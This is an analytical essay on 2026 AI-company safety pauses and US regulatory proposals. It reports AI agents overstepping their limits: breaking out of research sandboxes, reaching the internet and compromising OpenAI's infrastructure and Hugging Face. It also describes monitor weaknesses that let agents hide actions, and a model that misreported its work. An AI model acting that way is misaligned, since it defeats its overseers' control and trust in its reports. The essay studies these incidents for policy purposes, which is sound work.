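In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years as a precaution, to allow more safety checks, because the company could not take the weights back once it released them. An OpenAI vice-president said the team also wanted time to perfect the model. OpenAI released it the following month.

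### OpenAI's two pauses

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used to run code during training (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" but gives no amount.

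Part of this pause was repair work, since even a company with no concern for the public would have shut the agents out. OpenAI went further by keeping its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when it had stricter security requirements in place.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because that model had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical hacking ability and delayed parts of its development. A White House official said the company had volunteered this information. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns. But only 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

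OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This time monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had said staff should pause any activity behind a top-priority alert if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

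OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

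Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

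Both pauses cost money, and no law required them. But neither lasted long enough to show whether OpenAI would stay paused while a competitor pulled ahead.

### A model that never went on sale

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the release in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

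GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks. This was an improvement, but it was also part of the problem, because a model that persists may carry on when it should stop and ask. OpenAI could have sold the persistence and accepted the risk, so it did face a conflict between safety and revenue. It cancelled the release on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, when a new product would have been particularly useful to OpenAI.

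However, the decision only partly passes the test, because a model that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, and OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week.

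OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) places nearly two months after the cancellation and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The new model's capabilities were no less hazardous. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking and, for the first time in a public model, High for AI self-improvement. It also beat GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, so OpenAI lost several weeks of sales but ended up with a more competitive product.

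### Anthropic's late start

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would use the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. He said neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

The six-week delay could cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in revenue. That assumes the next model would have raised sales by a fifth from about $1.3 billion a week, the average in the company's latest reported quarter. But Anthropic might recover some of the time by using more chips or shortening later stages. The company also benefits from better protection for its model weights, which are among its most valuable property.

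Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. On 26 October, the company's prospectus had also listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. This makes the November announcement look less new, but it makes the delay easier to believe, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. It also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before its share sale raised $81 billion, a sum reported in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

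Anthropic has also put some general releases on hold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on new advanced models, while Tech Trenches says it covers some newer models until the filters against misuse improve. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so the hold costs it less because customers can still buy recent models.

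Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has accepted alone is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

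It is too early to know whether the delay will pass the third part of the test. If a competitor releases a much better model in December and Anthropic still waits until January, the case that it passes will be stronger.

Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Companies also stagger launches when chips are scarce or a product needs testing, so the restriction doesn't show that Google put safety ahead of revenue without evidence of why Google chose it and how much revenue it gave up.

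### Releases that went ahead

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some safety testers only days to examine new models, down from months. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published the accompanying safety document, though it could easily have afforded to wait. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card and published one the following month. When these documents come late, outsiders can't challenge the company's reasoning before people start using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

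Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without fully keeping an earlier promise. In 2023 it had said that by the time it reached ASL-3, its third level of protection, it would define the fourth, including the test results that would warn of danger. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy in force at the launch gave general thresholds for the fourth level but not the specific test results. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic therefore didn't break the rules in force at the launch, but it had loosened them before they could delay the model.

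GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and warned other customers that extra checks might interrupt legitimate tasks. This probably cost it some sales to security companies. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when testers tried to trick the model into hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also had other filters.

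OpenAI also set traps based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, which had preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both results can be true because the tests differed, but they show that it is risky to infer from one set of tests that a model is well behaved.

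OpenAI compromised on the Astra release by restricting the ability it considered most dangerous and selling the rest after a delay of weeks. That is more careful than releasing everything, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if most customers wanted the dangerous ability.

Meta and xAI have given outsiders less evidence to judge them by. Meta admitted in August that Muse had broken into another company during a test. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but his statement alone doesn't show how much Meta gave up. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, joined the calls for slower AI development, but xAI gives up nothing unless it slows its own work.

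### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin listed nine ways in which he thought Anthropic had departed from its principles. Amodei replied that the company's costly choices for safety over the same year "far outweigh" them. The table shows the two lists side by side in thezvi's order, so items in the same row are not matched to each other. Calvin's items are evidence against Anthropic's restraint if the company freely chose to move faster or loosen its limits.

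| Calvin's criticism | Counts against restraint? | Amodei's example | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips | Weakly, as ordinary business that also adds speed | Support for California's SB 53 | Partly: politically risky, but the law also binds rivals |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Yes | Strict biology filters | Yes |
| Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks | Yes | Delaying Mythos | Probably |
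| Heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | Yes | An essay asking for government power to block releases | No: advocacy without a clear loss of revenue |
| Dropping the promise to pause | Yes | A public clash with the US Department of War | Partly: it endangered the business, but held back no model |
| A weaker compliance framework | Yes | Support for limits on chip exports to China | Unclear: it upset partners but hampers competitors |
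| A misleading letter to Congress | No, this concerns honesty | Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Yes, though it also denies rivals a tool |
| The remark "you can't do safety from second place" | No, but it suggests a wish to lead | Detailed reports on risks | Weakly: they cost staff time, and the law requires some disclosure |
| A draft federal bill that would override some state laws | Partly | Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | No: costly, but it restrains nothing |

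The biology filters are Amodei's best example. Anthropic has kept them even though, he says, competitors advertise looser rules to win its customers. This is evidence that Anthropic does not relax its safeguards whenever a rival does. Its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies is also a strong example, because Amodei says no other frontier developer had followed.

Amodei calls the first four items on Calvin's list ordinary business that predates the call to slow down. This defence is weak because the computing contracts and the automated research are still speeding up AI. He defends the next two as necessary for flexibility and accepts that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

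Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to criticism of the draft bill by saying that the company had shared it with only a few congressional offices and would revise it to protect more state powers. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, published on thezvi, includes his statement but still calls the bill unacceptable. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, so the criticism may have had some effect.

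The items on the two lists have no common measure, so nobody can calculate a net result. Turning away biologists costs Anthropic sales but does not slow the research it pays for with half a trillion dollars of computing. The lists are compatible if Anthropic is willing to lose customers for safety but much less willing to lose its place at the frontier. That would also fit Amodei's belief that a company at the frontier has much more influence on its rivals' safety practices.

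### Staff and computing moved to safety

The money and staff a company has already committed to safety are better evidence of its priorities than a promise. The available figures come from the companies, and no outsider has published an audit of those figures.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features and each reassigned team had to meet security goals before returning to its normal work. Delaying features has a commercial cost, but the reassignment was temporary.

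In the autumn, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from model training and related teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, are now following. Some of these people may be among the earlier 150, so adding the figures could count them twice. It is also unclear whether safety's share of the company's work has grown, because the figures don't include the size of each team before and after the moves.

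Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This reflects a lot of work, but it may also show how insecure the company's systems were. Amodei considers the number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Much of this work protects trade secrets as well as the public, and a profitable company would pay for some of it anyway.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring for dangerous behaviour adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. This is not 20% of its total computing cost, because the company doesn't monitor everything. The expense is still substantial and recurring, and it is harder to stage for publicity than a brief pause. If an embedded evaluator could confirm the figure each quarter, outsiders would learn whether OpenAI keeps up this spending after a bad financial result.

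### When companies hold back

The companies have acted sooner against misuse by customers than against dangers from their own systems. Anthropic delayed Mythos and adopted strict biology filters because of what users might do, before anyone had used its models to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI did not expand its monitoring to all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools until after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One reason may be that releasing a model is a visible decision that someone must approve, while research continues every day without needing approval at each step. Anthropic's late start in November is a partial exception because it did not follow any particular incident, though there had been many over the summer.

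The companies made most of these decisions separately, with no agreement to stop together. But OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in the summer of 2026, so each had less reason to fear that the other would race ahead. Anthropic had no such reassurance when it delayed Mythos, but it was ahead at the time and could give up part of its lead without falling behind.

The hardest case would be a company that withholds a good model for months while trailing its rivals and without a recent incident. None of the delays clearly fits. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest on competitive pressure, but the model's defects made it easier to give up. The biology filters are more encouraging because Anthropic has kept them even though competitors use them to win over its customers. However, the filters restrict only one group of users, and everyone else can still buy the model.

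## How policymakers judge the risks and the companies' warnings

No law required most of these delays, and American politicians disagree about whether one should. Some doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify new rules. Others accept the danger but don't trust the companies that warn of it to police themselves or to help write the law.

### Growth, danger and distrust

President Donald Trump puts growth and competition first. On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI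 giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) says he thought existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign a bill setting new rules.

The Trump administration's main argument against state AI laws is rivalry with China. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state rules on AI and presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Complying with several states' rules does take developers some time, but that is a reason to have one set of rules rather than none.

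The administration has been more cautious in practice than Trump's words suggest. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates this caution to April, when Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. In June Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). Later that month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Officials seem to accept that AI makes hacking easier but reject talk of extinction. They prefer discretionary powers to duties written into law.

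Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, speaks of AI's "profound risks". Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that he led a bill to cancel Trump's December order, so that states could act while Congress decided what to do. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before anyone can sell them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that taking part would be compulsory. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote.

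Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently ban superintelligence. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that their bills would also restrict any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was working, and that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The training threshold is a tenth of the one California uses to define a frontier model. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, a much lower bar than being far more capable than any human. A court would have to decide which human and which tasks to use for the comparison.

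Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal reflects strong distrust of the companies. It would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter approved by Congress, and would require the company's executives to certify its safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't define "AI company".

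A group of senators is looking for checks that would not halt AI development in general. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under one version of their plan, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. Thune believes Congress can do this without harming America's position in the AI race. The plan's value depends mostly on what would count as "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish.

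The November elections strengthened those who want binding rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll is weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence, because the question combined AI with data centres and many local campaigns were about electricity bills and noise.

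Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone voted and Democrats stayed united, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

### What different rules would do to a company's decision

In the earlier example, a company that cared only about profit released a dangerous model because waiting would cost it $3 billion, while it expected to lose only $0.25 billion by releasing it. Each of the main proposals would change that comparison differently.

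A duty to publish test results or report incidents costs a company little directly. It mainly makes harm easier to trace, so the company is more likely to have to pay for it. Liability law also increases how much of the harm the company expects to pay for, though it can't pay more than it owns. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

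Fines have to be very large to matter to companies of this size. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, the company in the example would have to defy the order for 150 days before the fines matched the $3 billion it would save. Unlike a fine, a prison sentence is something a company can't take on for an executive.

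When officials can block a release, the decision depends on their judgment rather than the company's profits. They may be too cautious, since people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely for a medicine that arrived late. There may also be too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that compulsory testing would be limited by the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's small centre for AI standards and testing.

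Existing laws, such as California's SB 53, mostly require disclosure. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $1 billion, based on its revenue for the year to September. Britain's AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation but has no power to block them.

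### A voluntary accord and three bills

On 29 September, Trump signed what he called a "morally binding" accord with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed that day to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing these dates.

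Three bills would replace such promises with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The table adds details from the sponsors' offices and news reports, and gives the bills' status in early December.

| | White House accord | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
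| Who can block a model? | Nobody, under the accord itself | The commerce secretary | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval | The Commerce Department |
| Does it cover internal use? | Partly, through controls on models reaching systems unexpectedly | Yes, with testing before internal use | The approval requirement applies to release | Partly, through audits and disclosure when AI helps build AI |
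| What can a company lose? | Nothing beyond its reputation | Civil penalties, and damages for unintended actions that harm third parties | Permission to release the model | Civil or criminal penalties, in the July version |
| Status | Signed, but voluntary | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican | Put forward by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff | July version in committee; revised without its Republican co-author |

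The bills differ in who chooses the tester. An auditor that a developer hires, and can replace, has a reason not to upset its client. The July version of FRONTIER would require verification organisations to hold a licence, which they would risk losing if they were lenient. SAFE avoids the problem by using government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

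SAFE would also have applied most directly to the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the model most responsible, so a licence needed only for release would not have prevented the intrusion. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders, which closely matches what happened to Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, but as written it would not have covered the incident.

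SAFE is also the only one of the three bills that directly addresses pacing. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain ability, or how much computing and other resources go into developing them, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research.

The bill's main weakness is timing. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models can manage was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, the length would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. Even if growth were much slower, the rules would apply to a newer generation of models than the one they were written for.

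None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from the summer, when the original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Bullock had called its parent bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws. A federal minimum lets states correct a weak national law, but developers may have to follow several sets of rules, as the White House complains.

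None of these bills has become law. The SAFE sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. Don Beyer, one of the three sponsors, was still asking for comments in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Jay Obernolte, FRONTIER's Republican author, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could reach a vote in December. By 4 December he had not formally joined the revised version. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

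Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has told developers to report incidents. In October it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company would be unwise to ignore the people who can order its models offline, but it can't know in advance what they will tolerate, which a law could specify.

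### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics make two charges against developers that warn about their own products. One is that the warnings are marketing, since a model too dangerous to release must also be very good. The other is that the companies want rules only they can afford to follow, which would hold back start-ups and developers of open-weight models.

David Sacks, then Trump's top adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win influence over its regulators. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that year that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied holding that view. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued in 2023 that some heads of AI companies would profit from rules that protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

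The critics have interests too, so dismissing arguments because of a financial interest would rule out nearly everyone on both sides. Sacks is a venture capitalist and was defending an administration that was trying to override state laws Anthropic supported. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that strict rules might burden. Huang sells chips to developers, so a slowdown could reduce his sales, and Amodei wants Congress to ban Nvidia from selling its more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

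The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a subtler version of the charge in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). He sympathises with people who call the warnings scaremongering, because Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public and then sold a protected version two months later. But he accepts that Mythos probably was better at hacking and that a cautious launch was justified. He thinks Anthropic sincerely believes in its commitment to safety, and that this belief lets it pursue its business aggressively with a clear conscience. If he is right, looking for cynics inside the company is pointless, because sincere people can also make self-serving mistakes.

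Thompson also asks why Anthropic fought the government in June, when officials were doing what it claimed to want. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards, and answered that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. A company can consistently want the government to be able to block models and still object to a sudden order that gave no specific reasons. But Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same flaws is the marginal-risk argument, which developers have good commercial reasons to like.

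#### The leaked bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, is a better test than its public statements because the company wrote it for a few congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind it covers a developer of very large models only if the developer has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That would exempt most start-ups and many open-weight developers, but not Meta or a large Chinese company that the law could reach.

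That counts against the charge that Anthropic wants to overload small rivals with paperwork. The July version of FRONTIER also ties its heavier duties to spending on AI development (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which the Office of Rep. Obernolte presents as a way to spare smaller innovators. Rules can still hurt small companies indirectly. For example, if every customer comes to expect an independent audit, a start-up may have to buy one even if no law requires it.

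The draft gives more support to the suspicion that Anthropic wanted rules that would burden it little. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

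Anthony Cimino of Anthropic conceded that the threshold for harm probably needed another look, but said that the power to halt a model could be abused and that the government would keep its national-security powers and export controls, which officials used against Anthropic in June. thezvi thinks the court requirement puts business first, because a frontier model can do irreversible harm before a court rules. He would let officials block the model immediately and let the company challenge the order in court afterwards.

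Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position. By the end of November Amodei was asking for government authority to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on using new models to build newer ones. Cimino had said in October that the ideas about pacing were too new to have reached the draft. Whether the change came from new thinking or bad publicity, it would be consistent with a company that wants regulation but bargains over the details.

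#### Elections, the Pentagon and the share price

In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a rival network that wants lighter rules and opposes many state AI laws, has raised over $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The spending shows that both sides expect policy to affect their interests, but not whose account of the danger is right.

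The charge of marketing does not fit Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon well. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk. This endangered Anthropic's government business and gave customers who feared the same treatment a reason to leave. The refusal may have won the company admirers elsewhere. It also concerned what a government might do with AI, so it is only indirect evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

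Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a delay and called for new laws, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A critic could say that frightening people had raised the share price. But the shares had slid the week before, when Axios reported employees' fears about unreleased models, so someone else could say that alarm had hurt them.

Neither inference is safe. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and prices often swing widely while investors work out what a newly listed company is worth. On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, which could have moved the price by itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) dates Amodei's post to Monday night, and if that is right, most or all of the day's trading came before it. An analyst would have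 to compare many warnings with the movement of other technology shares on the same days to learn anything useful. Evidence from one such day in September points the other way, as AI-related shares fell worldwide after several companies' leaders called for a slower pace.

Warnings can also hurt a company in court. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models, and a company that has publicly described the danger will find it harder to claim ignorance. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer silence, though investors could sue if a prospectus left out a known risk.

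A company's motive to exaggerate a risk is a good reason to seek outside evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. AISI and the FBI, which don't sell AI models, have supplied such evidence on hacking. On misbehaving agents, it came from Hugging Face, which was the victim and had no wish to advertise OpenAI's products. No outside body has a comparable test for extinction risk, so the case for it depends much more on the companies' word, and suspicion of their motives should carry more weight there.

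### What the companies now ask for

OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) lists the proposed requirements: common testing protocols, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, monitoring for misalignment, written notice when a model gets around security controls, and alignment tests that a model must pass before release. She observes that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. OpenAI had already begun or promised much of this, so the rules would have cost it less than they would have cost a competitor starting from nothing.

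On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. Most safety proposals would let a developer continue once it had shown that its system was safe, but a limit on capability would stop it even then. To write such a limit into law, legislators would need a way to measure the gap between people and machines, and they would have to decide how large a gap to allow.

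Amodei's proposals are more detailed. Common Dreams lists five:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work within each company, with access like an employee's.
4. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
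5. Companies would have to meet set safety thresholds before advancing further.

The fourth would probably burden developers the most. If a developer now uses each new model for research immediately, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers on the older model for that long after every major advance. The wait would be hard to enforce, though, because a company could release many small improvements and claim that none was a new model. The effect of the fifth depends on who sets the thresholds. If the companies set them, the law might simply enforce promises that the companies could later weaken.

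Amodei's list and the SAFE AI Act overlap heavily. Both include evaluators inside companies, checks before internal use, a power to block models and some control over speed. The Act's clearest addition is its liability rules, which would also be the hardest part for a developer to plan for, because nobody can know in advance what a court will award.

Casar answered Amodei the same evening with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, whereas Amodei thinks people can learn to control it given more time. An open letter from campaign groups, published by ARI (2026) in September, takes a position between the two, asking for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. The signatories could support every item on Amodei's list and still object if Anthropic drafted the details.

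### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Several of these executives have now said they want a slower pace. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff, the MONITOR Act's author, partly explains why they still need Congress. He sees "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, in which a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. As the worked example showed, a company that cared only about profit would not wait even if its rival did, so it would need a law to make it wait.

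Companies that do care about the danger face a legal obstacle, because American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree among themselves to restrict what they sell. Two developers that agreed to hold back their best models could be taken to court for forming a cartel, however good their reasons. The rule has some benefit for customers, because companies could otherwise use safety as an excuse to sell old models at high prices. If Congress ordered a delay, or gave officials the power to approve and supervise an agreement, the companies would have legal protection and the public would have some control over the terms.

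A private agreement would also be hard to check. Much of the progress happens inside companies, where rivals can't see it, and no developer wants to show its training plans to a competitor. Government evaluators could confirm that every company was following the limits without passing on trade secrets. They could also act against a company that had never joined, whereas a private agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would leave Meta and xAI free to overtake them.

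Congress can't order Chinese developers to wait, but it can limit their access to chips. In early December, lawmakers were negotiating over adding export restrictions to a defence bill that they had to pass before the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI both support these restrictions. The charge of burdening rivals is strongest here, because the restrictions would slow the Chinese companies that make the cheapest alternatives to Anthropic and OpenAI's models. A longer lead over China might also give American developers room to slow down, but none of the export measures would require them to use it that way.

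To limit the pace of AI development, officials would also need a way to measure it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office presents as a response to the July letter from AI employees, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. The bill would not slow development. But officials now depend largely on figures that the companies choose to publish, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI development Claude leads, and that reliance would make a limit hard to enforce.
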